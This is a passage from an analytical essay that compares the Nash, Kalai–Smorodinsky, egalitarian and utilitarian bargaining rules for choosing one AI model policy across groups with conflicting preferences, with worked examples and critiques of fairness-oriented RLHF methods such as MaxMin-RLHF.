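In the example the line runs from (0, 0) to (10, 6), so b = 0.6a. It meets the frontier between Y and X where 0.6a = 10 − a, which gives (6.25, 3.75). The groups use Y in 15 cases out of 16 and X in the other, and each gets 62.5 per cent of its largest possible gain.

With two groups this fraction is never below one half, because a coin toss between their favourites already gives each group at least half of its ideal gain. The Nash solution has the same guarantee. A compromise between the two rules satisfies neither independence of irrelevant alternatives nor individual monotonicity, as Rachmilevitch shows in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*. Among rules that always give each party at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky utilities, here (6, 3.75), only the Nash solution satisfies the first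 property and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies the second.

### The theorem of 1975

Howard Raiffa proposed the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in 1953 for use by an impartial arbiter, according to Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979). Kalai and Smorodinsky later proved that for two parties it is the only rule that satisfies the axioms of efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity.

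The proof starts by rescaling utilities, as Nash's does. Dividing A's utilities by 10 and B's by 6 moves the ideal point to (1, 1), X to (1, 0), Y to (0.6, 0.67) and Z to (0, 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky point becomes (0.625, 0.625).

A smaller problem has a feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.625, 0.625) and (0, 1). Swapping the groups leaves this set unchanged, so symmetry requires equal utilities, and the only efficient point with equal utilities is (0.625, 0.625).

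Finally, put back the missing options, including Y. The feasible set grows, while the fallback and both ideal utilities stay the same. By individual monotonicity A does not lose, because B's ideal is unchanged, and B does not lose, because A's is. Each group must therefore get at least 0.625. Since (0.625, 0.625) is efficient in the full problem too, no other feasible point gives both groups that much. Undoing the rescaling gives (6.25, 3.75). (If A's favourite policy also benefited B, the point (1, 0) might not be feasible. The proof then adds the points the groups could reach by throwing utility away, which creates no new efficient points.)

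Nash's proof adds options to the feasible set that the groups don't have. The Kalai–Smorodinsky proof uses a smaller set containing only options they do have, so people who distrust Nash's imaginary options have less to object to. It relies instead on monotonicity, though Roth points out that the theorem needs only a weak form of it, covering expansions of the feasible set that leave both groups' ideal payoffs unchanged.

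The usual defence of monotonicity is that a party's bargaining position improves when it can get more whatever the other side demands. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, replies that this is not generally true, with Nash's demand game and Rubinstein's model of haggling as counterexamples. That is a good objection to using the rule to predict how parties will bargain. An arbitrator can still want monotonicity so that no group has reason to oppose a better technology.

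### What a party could have hoped for

The intuition behind the rule comes from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), which criticised Nash's solution for responding too little to the shape of the feasible set, and to the ideal point in particular. Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, illustrates the criticism with two disputes. In the first, two parties can divide one unit of utility any way they like, and half each is the natural outcome. The second is the same, except that the second party can never get more than half. Nash's rule still recommends half each, which gives the second party the most it could get and the first party only half of its own maximum. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule recommends two thirds for the first party and one third for the second.

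This argument depends only on the ratio of the two parties' ideals. Driesen sees no obvious reason for either party to demand more than before if both ideals fell from 1 to 0.8.

Driesen offers this as a psychological claim that people who could hope for more ask for more, which affects where real negotiations end. An arbitrator also needs the premise that what a party could have hoped for gives it some claim. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known attempt to supply such a premise.

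### Gauthier's relative concession

Gauthier wanted to derive morality from what self-interested people could rationally agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* contrasts this with the theories of John Rawls and John Harsanyi, in which people choose principles under conditions that guarantee impartiality, so a single person could in principle make the choice. Gauthier's parties have partly conflicting interests and must bargain.

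The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) summarises Gauthier's proposal, minimax relative concession, in two steps. Each party first claims the largest share of the gain from cooperation that it could get, which in the example is 10 for A and 6 for B. The parties then choose the distribution that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, where a relative concession is the fraction of its claim that a party gives up.

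| Outcome | A's relative concession | B's relative concession |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 100% |
| Y | 40% | 33.3% |
| Y in 15 cases of 16, X in the other | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Z | 100% | 0% |

Every other agreement requires one of the groups to concede more than 37.5 per cent. So neither group can object that it concedes too much without proposing that the other concede even more. For two parties, minimising the largest concession always gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

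The main criticism concerns the opening claims. Binmore argues that the second step is essentially Nash's demand game, so the first step is irrelevant. Claims carry no penalty and bind nobody, and a party interested only in its own payoff has no reason to measure concessions from them. Binmore also denies that any bargaining rule follows from rationality alone, without a description of how the parties negotiate.

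This seriously damages Gauthier's attempt to derive the rule from rational self-interest, but it does much less damage to the position of an arbitrator who simply thinks equal relative concessions are fair. *Morals by Agreement* was also challenged on fairness. *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification* argues against Gauthier's claim that the principle defines "essential justice". By 1993 Gauthier had abandoned several key parts of the theory and stopped defending the book, though he still believed in a morality based on agreement. Twenty years later he was asking which terms you would accept if, impossibly, you could choose them together with everybody else. An arbitrator could ask the same question, which doesn't depend on anyone's opening claim.

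### Three or more groups

Suppose Y is unavailable and a third group, C, joins the talks. C only wants the model to stop refusing, so it values X and Z at 5 each and the present model at 0. The ideal point is (10, 6, 5). If the groups use X with probability x and Z with probability z, then A gets a fraction x of its ideal, B gets z, and C gets x + z. These fractions are equal only when x and z are both zero. The equal-fraction rule therefore selects the present model, although a coin toss between X and Z would give (5, 3, 5) and make all three groups better off.

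This is Roth's example in different units, and he used it to show that the trouble is not peculiar to this rule. With three or more parties, no rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and even the weak form of monotonicity. An efficient rule must always use X or Z in the example, so C gets its full 5. Now let the developer add a policy W that is worth 10 to A, 6 to B and nothing to C. The fallback and the ideals are unchanged. If we measure each group's utility as a fraction of its ideal, the problem has become symmetric, because each policy fully satisfies two groups and does nothing for the third. Efficiency and symmetry then require two thirds for everyone. C drops from 5 to 3.33, although the menu has only grown. (Roth's enlarged feasible set is bigger than this one, but adding W is enough.)

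The standard repair, from Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983), is to make the lowest fraction as high as possible, then make the second-lowest as high as possible among the outcomes that achieve this, and so on. Before W arrives, the lowest fraction cannot exceed one half, and the repaired rule selects the coin toss, with C getting everything it wants. Gauthier's principle also selects the coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* credits Gauthier with showing that his principle and the equal-fraction rule can differ once there are three parties.

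The repair has two drawbacks. Imai's theorem needs a weaker monotonicity axiom, which protects a group only if the other groups could already have had, among themselves, every combination of utilities that the new options give them. W gives A and B a new combination, in which both have everything they want, so the axiom permits C's loss. The repaired rule also gives absolute priority to whichever group has the lowest fraction. If the only way to raise one group from 50 to 51 per cent is to bring all the others down from 90 to 52, the rule requires it.

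Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, unlike the unweighted Nash solution, a group gains nothing by registering more organisations. If A splits into two organisations with the same preferences, each gets the same fraction of its maximum possible gain as A did before, so the outcome does not change. But like the other symmetric bargaining rules, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution ignores how many members each group has.

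Driesen characterises weighted versions for parties that differ in bargaining strength, and a developer might use membership as the weight. If A has 60 per cent of the members and the fractions must stand in the ratio 60 to 40, the outcome is (7.14, 2.86). But this reverses the splitting problem, because a group now loses by being split. If A consists of two organisations with 30 per cent each, each has a smaller weight than B, and the outcome is (5.29, 4.24). Like-minded organisations would therefore have good reason to merge before the talks, whereas merging makes no difference under the weighted Nash solution.

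### Extreme ideals

The rule gives more to a group whose best possible outcome is better, even if that outcome would leave others with nothing. Suppose the developer adds a stronger form of X, worth 12 to A and still worth 0 to B. The Nash solution stays at Y. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the new policy one seventh of the time and moves from (6.25, 3.75) to (6.86, 3.43), so B loses because A's best possible outcome has improved.

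Gauthier's reasoning supports the move, since at Y group A would now be giving up half of its claim and B only a third. Whether that is persuasive depends on why A's ideal is high. Counting the ideal seems reasonable if A can benefit a great deal from a good model, but much less so if A puts a great value on having the model entirely to itself. The rule treats both cases the same because it uses only the utilities.

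The definition of the ideal point excludes policies that push others below the fallback, so no party strengthens its claim by wanting them. A policy that leaves others exactly at the fallback still counts in full.

### Predicting incomes fairly

*Maximin Relative Improvement* applies the rule to machine learning. A developer must use one predictive model for several groups of people, and improving it for one group often makes it worse for another. The groups are the bargainers. The fallback is a baseline that ignores all personal information, for example by predicting the average income for everybody, and each group's ideal is the model that would predict best for that group alone. A model's relative improvement for a group is

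(baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − error of the group's best model)

and the method selects the model whose lowest relative improvement across the groups is as high as possible. For more than two groups it adopts Imai's refinement, but it leaves open how to compute the answer efficiently as the number of groups grows.

The running example needs lotteries to make the feasible set convex. Under the paper's assumptions lotteries are unnecessary, because averaging two models gives a third that does at least as well for every group as a lottery between them. Those assumptions hold for linear regression but not in general for large neural networks. A second theorem guarantees that no group does worse than under the baseline, because the baseline scores zero for every group and the best achievable minimum score therefore cannot be negative. A third theorem shows that a model fitted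 to a sample approaches the best achievable minimum score at a rate of one over the square root of the sample size. This guarantee is weakest when some group has very little to gain, since the method then divides by a number close to zero.

The experiments use American census data from 2018 to predict the incomes of full-time workers. They cover 400 cases, combining 50 states, two ways of dividing the workers (by sex and by race) and four predictors taken one at a time. In 26 per cent of cases, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. In the most striking case, North Dakota, age is about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes as for predicting white workers' incomes. A standard alternative, minimax regret, minimises the largest shortfall from any group's own best model. It gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement and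 white workers −74 per cent, which is worse than the baseline. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups 57 per cent.

The equal percentages follow from the method's definition, so they are not evidence that it is fairer. The experiments do show that the choice of rule often matters on real data, and that equalizing percentages can take more from one group than it gives the other. If white workers' largest possible improvement is one unit, non-white workers could gain about ten. Moving from minimax regret to equal percentages leaves non-white workers roughly 2.5 units worse off and white workers 1.3 units better off. Both groups' units measure errors in predicting the same quantity, so arguably they are comparable and the method ignores something relevant.

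The paper says its criterion corresponds exactly to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but this is true only if no group's best model puts another group below the baseline. Rachmilevitch and Roth both exclude such outcomes when they define the ideal point, but the paper does not. This matters in North Dakota, where a model that gives non-white workers 82 per cent already leaves white workers below the baseline, so the model that gives non-white workers 100 per cent must do so too.

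Suppose X in the running example is worth −2 to B instead of 0. Under the usual definition, A's ideal is then 8.67, the most A can get without pushing B below the fallback, and the outcome is (5.85, 4.05). If A's ideal is instead 10, the most A can get regardless of what happens to B, the outcome is (6.19, 3.71). B does worse in the second case because A's ideal includes gains that A could get only by pushing B below the fallback, which the usual definition excludes.

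### A citation without the rule

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky but uses neither solution. Its method adjusts a language model's answers to moral dilemmas to fit a particular country. It runs the model with four prompts, three describing age groups in that country and one describing the country as a whole, and averages the four answers. It then looks for an answer near the average that doesn't strongly conflict with any of the four.

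Dao-Sy and colleagues call this search bargaining-inspired. A prompt's gain is how much closer a candidate answer is to that prompt's own answer than the unadjusted model's answer was. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would divide each gain by its largest possible value and equalise the resulting fractions. Dao-Sy and colleagues instead divide all the gains by the same number, count losses more heavily than gains, and average the results, so a large gain under one prompt can make up for a loss under another. Most of the weight in the search goes to a separate term for closeness to the group average.

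The method brought six of the seven models tested 10 to 24 per cent closer to people's recorded preferences. Most of the improvement came from the panel of prompts and from pooling decisions within each country, so even the step that loosely resembles bargaining contributed little.

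## The case for the egalitarian solution

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select the same policy whatever units the groups use. The egalitarian solution takes the units at face value and gives every group the same gain over the fallback. If the fallback is (d₁, d₂), it selects the best feasible point at which

a − d₁ = b − d₂

In the running example this means a = b. That line meets the frontier between Z and Y, where b = 6 − a/3, at (4.5, 4.5). To reach that point, the groups use Y in three quarters of cases and Z in the rest. A does worse and B does better than under either of the other rules.

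### From resource monotonicity to fixed proportions

The main argument for the egalitarian solution rests on resource monotonicity, the requirement that no group lose when the menu of feasible outcomes grows. In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) showed what this requirement implies, and a small example conveys the idea. Suppose a rule that meets the requirement selects (6, 4) for groups A and B from one menu and (5, 5) from another. A third menu contains only the outcomes feasible under both. The first menu includes everything on the third, so B, who gets 4 from the first, can get at most 4 from the third. Comparing the second menu with the third in the same way shows that A can get at most 5. The rule therefore gives the groups at most (5, 4) on the third menu. But if A can pass part of its spare unit to B at (6, 4), and B can do the same for A at (5, 5), the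 two larger menus share an outcome slightly better than (5, 4) for both groups. That outcome is also on the third menu, so the rule leaves both groups worse off than they need to be.

To avoid such waste, the outcomes from all menus must lie on a single rising path that starts at the fallback. If we also require that multiplying everybody's utilities by the same number multiplies the outcome by that number, the path must be a straight line. The groups then gain in the same ratio whatever is on the menu. Kalai called these rules proportional solutions. Requiring symmetry makes the ratio one to one, which gives the egalitarian solution.

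Kıbrıs states that, for two parties, only the egalitarian solution satisfies symmetry, resource monotonicity, a weak form of efficiency, and invariance to shifting a party's zero. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, gives a version for the whole proportional family that relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives, a weaker monotonicity condition, and continuity, which means that small changes in the feasible set never make the outcome jump. Carvalho proves that continuity is unnecessary when the frontier slopes everywhere, as it does in the running example. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extend the idea to disputes in which smaller coalitions can also make their own agreements. Given some other weak axioms, egalitarian solutions are again the only monotonic ones.

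### The price in units

Suppose A now reports its utilities for X, Y and Z as 20, 12 and 0. A's preferences haven't changed, but the egalitarian solution moves to (5.14, 5.14), which the groups reach by using Y in 3/7 of cases and Z in 4/7. In its old units A gets 2.57 instead of 4.5, so A loses by reporting larger numbers. Doubling A's scale has the same effect as keeping the old scale and requiring A's gain to be half the other group's.

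Whoever applies the rule must therefore make an interpersonal comparison, judging that one unit of utility for A matters as much as one for B. Defenders of the rule accept this comparison openly, partly because of Kalai's argument that any rule that leaves no group worse off when more options become available must use a fixed exchange rate between the groups' utilities.

Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (1977) reaches a similar conclusion from different conditions. It requires weak efficiency, a gain for each party, a condition on sequences of bargaining problems, and a solution that holds under a set of utility rescalings large enough to move any fallback to zero. A two-party rule that meets these conditions must equalise gains on some pair of ordinal scales. An ordinal scale keeps a party's ranking of outcomes but may stretch some intervals more than others,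 so these scales need not match the ones inferred from choices between lotteries. The theorem shows that suitable scales exist, but an arbitrator still has to find them.

One way to compare utilities between people is to use utilities with a concrete meaning. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, mentions willingness to pay, and contrasts this with the view that utilities are meaningless numbers. Another comes from Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*. In their model, two people divide inputs, and each uses their own technology to turn their share into output. They prove that the egalitarian rule is the only one that is efficient, treats people with identical utility functions equally, and never lets better technology hurt anyone. They suggest giving the value 1 to the best outcome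 each person can conceive of under any possible technology.

This rescaling could change the result in the running example considerably. If the best imaginable model is worth 20 to A and 10 to B, equal gains on the new scales correspond to (6.67, 3.33) on the old ones. Unlike the Kalai–Smorodinsky ideal, these reference points stay fixed when the menu changes, so the rule remains monotonic. Chen and Maskin observe that nobody has to judge one person better off than another. Somebody does still have to decide that the two best imaginable outcomes should count equally.

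a comparison in all but name.

### Weak efficiency and leximin

Requiring equal gains can be wasteful when the frontier does not slope downward. Suppose X and Z are too expensive to build, so Y is the only alternative to the present model. The mixtures of the two lie on a straight line from (0, 0) to (6, 4), and the only point on it with equal gains is (0, 0), so the rule, taken literally, keeps the present model. Theorists usually avoid this result by assuming that a group can throw utility away, which makes (4, 4) feasible. That outcome is weakly efficient, because no feasible outcome is better for both groups, but it is not fully efficient, because Y would give A two more units without reducing B's gain.

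The usual fix, called leximin, applies Imai's procedure to the gains themselves. It makes the smallest gain as large as possible, then the next smallest. When only Y is available, leximin selects (6, 4).

Leximin has a drawback too. If the developer finds the money to build Z, leximin selects (4.5, 4.5), and A falls from 6 to 4.5 because there are more options. The plain rule would have moved from (4, 4) to (4.5, 4.5). Leximin thus restores full efficiency but gives up resource monotonicity, which was the best reason for wanting equal gains. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch 2012) points out that leximin is also discontinuous, so a tiny change in the options can change its outcome sharply. If the new policy were worth 4.01 to B and nothing to A, the outcome would drop from (6, 4) to almost exactly (4, 4), with A losing almost two units and B gaining less than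 a hundredth of one.

Even so, an arbitrator would have to justify withholding two units that A could have received without anyone else losing, just to keep a guarantee about future sets of options.

### Equal gains and Rawls

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also gave priority to the worst off, but he compared people's levels of advantage, such as their total income and opportunities, while the egalitarian solution compares their gains over a fallback. Suppose the present model leaves A's members at level 5 and B's at level 1, on the same scale as the gains. Equal gains of 4.5 would bring them to 9.5 and 5.5, leaving the gap at 4. Maximising the lowest level would give A a gain of 1.5 and B a gain of 5.5, bringing both to 6.5.

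The egalitarian solution is therefore only as fair as its fallback. Rawls thought that a division reflecting each side's power to threaten the other could not be a conception of justice. Someone who considers the fallback unjust has little reason to want equal gains from it.

### MaxMin-RLHF

The best-known use of egalitarian ideas in training language models also compares levels. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback fails minorities when it uses a single reward model, and they propose a replacement.

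Their "impossibility" theorem starts from the fact that a single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much feedback each group supplies. If 80 per cent of the feedback comes from people who choose a long answer nine times in ten, and the rest from people who choose it one time in ten, the model learns that people choose it 74 per cent of the time. The theorem concerns a group's alignment gap, which is the difference between what the group would get from a model trained for it alone and what it gets from the shared one. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this gap is at least a constant times

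ε(1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The smaller and more unusual the group, the larger the unavoidable gap. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this. The theorem rules out a perfect fit for such a group, but the gap it guarantees may be small, and any single model that serves people who disagree will leave some gap.

The replacement learns a separate reward model for each group. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, an algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

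min over groups u of [average reward of u under π] − β × D(π, reference)

The reference is the model before this stage of training, D measures how much the new model's answers differ from the reference's, and β sets the size of the penalty. At each step the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the model in that group's favour.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model even then, to write film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated feedback favoured positive reviews and one fifth favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the max-min version produced reviews that were both positive and short. A second experiment measured how well a single reward model predicts each group's choices. When the groups were the same size, it was right 67 per cent of the time for one and 70 per cent for the other.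 When the first group was ten times larger, it was right 72 per cent of the time for that group and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than random guessing.

The largest experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and later judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original model, with the larger group's figure first when group sizes differ.

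| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5, 60.0 | 56.0, 52.0 | 55.1, 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5, 56.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 54.0, 46.0 |
| Third | 57.8, 55.6 | 55.9, 52.6 | 56.0, 45.0 |

Max-min training raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the ten-to-one models, and the larger group's win rate did not fall. But the max-min models appear to have trained on equal numbers from each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. There the second group's advantage is 8, 2 and 3 points, but the test had only 50 prompts, so differences of that size could easily be chance.

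### The lowest reward is not the lowest gain

MaxMin-RLHF maximises the lowest learned reward, while the egalitarian solution maximises the lowest gain over a fallback. The two coincide in the running example because the present model is worth 0 to both groups, but they do not coincide in general. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers, which depend only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to all of A's rewards, including its reward for the present model, would therefore leave the predicted choices unchanged. But it would move the max-min policy from a gain of 4.5 for each group to gains of 0.75 for A and 5.75 for B. Subtracting each group's reward for the fallback would fix this, but would not settle what a unit of learned reward means.

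Without a fallback, the method also doesn't protect groups from ending up worse off. Suppose the present model gives group A a reward of 5 and group B a reward of 0, and the only alternative gives A 3 and B 5. Max-min training mixes the two until both groups get about 3.6. This leaves A worse off than before, so A would have vetoed it. The penalty for leaving the reference model discourages large changes, but it is the same for every group and doesn't guarantee any of them a minimum reward.

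Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *MPO*. They trained Qwen 2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless and humorous, treating the three aims much as Chakraborty and colleagues treated groups. On helpfulness, the MaxMin-RLHF models won only 44.6 per cent of comparisons with the reference model under a weak penalty and 46.1 per cent under a strong one. Their own method raised the lowest win rate across the three aims to 46.3 per cent under the weak penalty and 53.1 per cent under the strong one. It also takes less computation, because it combines models already trained for one aim each, without further reinforcement learning.

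Wang and colleagues warn that if one reward model always gives lower scores than the others, it will largely determine the max-min result. They therefore normalise each reward before comparing them, by subtracting the best penalised reward that a model trained for that aim alone could achieve. Their method then minimises the largest shortfall from these best rewards. This removes the arbitrary constants, but it is a different rule from equal gains. In the running example, ignoring the penalty, it selects (7, 3), where each group is 3 short of its best outcome.

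### Small groups

Training a separate reward model for each group also requires enough data from each one. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (*SharedRep-RLHF*, 2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF does badly when the group it is meant to protect supplies little of the feedback. Their alternative learns features common to all groups from everybody's comparisons, and uses each group's data only to weight those features.

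In a film-review task where the minority supplied 1 per cent of the data, its average score was 0.59 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.69 under the new method, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the true rewards. On school mathematics problems, the new method was better when the minority's share of the data was 10 per cent or less, but MaxMin-RLHF was better at 15 and 20 per cent. Sharing features seems to help most when a group has too little data of its own.

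### One group that is hard to please

The most serious objection to equal gains is that a group with little to gain can keep everyone else's gains low. Suppose B's utilities are a tenth of what they were, so that Y is worth 0.4 to B and Z is worth 0.6, and suppose this reflects a real difference in how much the groups stand to gain. Because B gains so little from either option, the egalitarian solution now uses Z in about 90 per cent of cases and gives each group 0.58. Switching entirely to Y would raise A's gain by 5.42 and lower B's by only 0.18.

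Mukherjee and colleagues prove a lemma that makes the objection sharper. Under their assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferred answers are most spread out, so max-min training may concentrate on people who hardly mind which answer they get. (This can be true only if the groups' rewards share a common zero, since adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which is lowest without changing anybody's preferences.)

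Leximin is a sufficient reply when the groups' interests don't conflict. If a third group valued every new policy at 1, strict equality would limit A and B to 1 as well, but leximin would give them 4.5 each. Leximin does not help A in the example above, where every improvement for A makes B worse off.

Another reply is to soften the priority for the worst off. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the max-min objective as the limiting case of a wider family of rules. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes a similar family that runs from the lowest reward, through the average, to the highest. One intermediate rule minimises e^(−a) + e^(−b). With the original utilities, it selects about (5.32, 4.23), which is closer to Y than (4.5, 4.5) is. The method in *APPA* adjusts the groups' weights during training, giving more weight to groups with low past rewards but never ignoring any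 group. On survey questions, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, it improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28 per cent over simple averaging. In most settings it also achieved a higher average score than max-min training.

Softening the rule in this way gives up fixed proportions, so it no longer guarantees that no group loses when the menu grows. Kalai's proportional solutions keep that guarantee. If the arbitrator sets the ratio of gains at ten to one in the example with B's smaller utilities, the outcome is (4.5, 0.45), and the groups again use Y in three quarters of cases. But the arbitrator has to set the ratio in advance and keep to it, because if the ratio changed with each new menu, a group could lose when the menu grew.

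## The case for adding up utilities instead

When B's utilities were divided by ten, the egalitarian solution gave A 5.42 units less than policy Y and B 0.18 more. Anyone who finds that exchange unreasonable has already weighed one group's loss against the other's gain. Utilitarianism applies the same weighing to every choice by selecting the policy with the largest total utility.

### Harsanyi's theorem

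In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about an arbitrator who ranks options on behalf of several parties. It has three assumptions.

- Each party's preferences among lotteries satisfy the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern.
- The arbitrator's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same conditions.
- If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the arbitrator.

The arbitrator must then rank options by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. If the arbitrator also prefers any change that benefits one party without harming the others, all the weights are positive.

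The running example shows why. A coin toss between Y and the present model gives the groups (3, 2). A lottery that yields X with probability 0.3, Z with probability one third, and the present model otherwise gives them the same. Both groups are indifferent between these lotteries, so the arbitrator must be too. Under the second assumption, the arbitrator's score for a lottery is the average of its prizes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the present model scores zero, half of Y's score must equal 0.3 times X's score plus a third of Z's. Once the arbitrator has scored X and Z, the score of every other option follows, and it is always a weighted sum of a and b.

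Ranking options by the Nash product violates the second assumption. X and Z both have a product of 0, so a coin toss between them should be no better than either, but its product is 15. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the assumption is at fault, because an arbitrator who thinks X and Z equally good may still prefer a coin toss, which gives both groups a chance. His objection seems right to me when the parties are people with claims of their own, and it is the main reason to resist the theorem.

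### The exchange rate

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify how much weight each group's utility should get. With the original numbers, X and Y tie at 10 and Z scores 6. Doubling A's numbers raises X to 20 and Y to 16, so X wins. Halving them instead lowers X to 5 and Y to 7, so Y wins. If a unit of A's utility counts for less than a third of a unit of B's, Z wins. The winner therefore depends on the exchange rate between the groups' utilities, which their choices among lotteries do not reveal.

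Harsanyi proposed that the arbitrator imagine having an equal chance of being each person affected. Someone in that position would want the highest average utility. But to calculate that average, the arbitrator must still judge whether it is better to be a member of A under X or a member of B under Z.

If an arbitrator can make such judgements, adding up utilities has two practical advantages. It needs no fallback, because subtracting a fixed amount from each group's utility never changes which policy has the largest total. It also accounts for group size without adjustment, since a group with twice as many members contributes twice as many utilities.

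Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, take average utility as the goal of training language models and cite Harsanyi's theorem in support. They show that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback can miss this goal badly. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer one answer by 1 unit and the other 30 per cent prefer a second answer by 10 units. On average the second answer is better by 2.3 units. But in the standard model of noisy choice, the first group picks its favourite only 73 per cent of the time, while the second group almost always picks its own. The first answer therefore wins about 51 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward. Making the minority's preference a hundred times stronger would barely change this, because the minority already picks its favourite almost every time.

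Aouad and colleagues propose a replacement that fits a reward to agree with as many individual comparisons as possible. They prove that this method ranks answers by average utility if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations based on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. But the 70–30 example is not symmetric, and there the method would still favour the first answer. The exchange rate also depends on the assumption that everybody's choices are equally noisy, so someone who chooses more consistently is counted as caring more.

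### One person and several moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare bargaining among moral theories with a sum that weights the value each theory gives to an option by a person's degree of belief in that theory. Their main argument against the Nash rule starts by taking the logarithm of the weighted product:

p·log(a − d₁) + (1 − p)·log(b − d₂)

Maximising the product of gains is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms, so the Nash rule also involves adding. A logarithm rises more and more slowly, so an extra unit counts for less when a theory's gain is already large. The rule therefore tends to favour options that are fairly good according to every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this tendency as aversion to moral risk.

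But a and b are expected utilities, which already average over the results of any lottery. A new policy worth exactly 5 to A and 3 to B in every conversation would have a product of 15. A single coin toss between X and Z has the same expected utilities and therefore the same product, so the Nash rule ranks the two equally, even though the toss is certain to leave one group with nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with a donor who doesn't know whether relieving poverty or helping animals does more good. Many people in this position want to split the money between the two. The Nash rule supports splitting it, but equally supports tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winning cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that these donors would be just as happy with the coin.

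An ordinary sum also ranks the coin toss equally with a compromise that has the same expected utilities. The argument therefore removes one reason to prefer the Nash rule, by showing that the rule doesn't favour compromises for being safer, but it doesn't show that the sum is better at finding safe compromises. In the donor case, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that either each extra pound does less good than the last, in which case a sum can also favour dividing the money, or dividing it is no better after all.

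They prefer a version of the sum that first puts the theories on a common scale, for example by giving each the same range or variance across the options. This scaling is itself a comparison between theories. With equal ranges in the running example, X and Z each score 1 and Y scores 0.6 + 0.67 = 1.27, so this sum and the Nash rule both select Y. Equal variances give the same result. An option that nobody would choose can distort the scales, but measuring the spread only among efficient options prevents this. The sum also avoids a second problem they find in the Nash rule, whose result can depend on whether two choices are made together or separately.

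They grant the Nash rule one advantage. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that insects can suffer may still have to devote her life to them if she maximises a sum, because there are about 10¹⁹ insects. A small group with intense preferences can dominate a sum in the same way. Suppose B has 1 per cent of the members and its utilities are really a thousand times larger than the table shows. The sum, weighted by membership, is then 9.9 for X, about 46 for Y and 60 for Z, so 1 per cent of the people get their favourite policy. The factor of a thousand does not affect the weighted Nash rule, which uses X in 97.5 per cent of cases and Y in the rest. This protection can fail if the fallback is terrible for the larger group. If the fallback were worth −3,000 to A and 0 to B in the original units, the Nash rule would select Z even though A has 99 per cent of the members.

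The tentative verdict against bargaining comes from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 draft, and the published paper is more balanced. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) quotes the published paper's conclusion that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

Kaczmarek and colleagues themselves defend bargaining, objecting that maximising summed utility rarely divides anything. If a donor has 60 per cent confidence in a theory on which deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a theory that reverses the ratio, maximising the sum sends every dollar to deworming. Their proposal gives each theory control of a share of the money equal to the donor's confidence in it, and uses the Nash solution to settle any trades that benefit both. They disagree about using lotteries when a choice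 cannot be split. One version of their proposal would give a person with 10 per cent confidence in a theory that requires killing one person to save two a 10 per cent chance of doing it. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

### From one person to several groups

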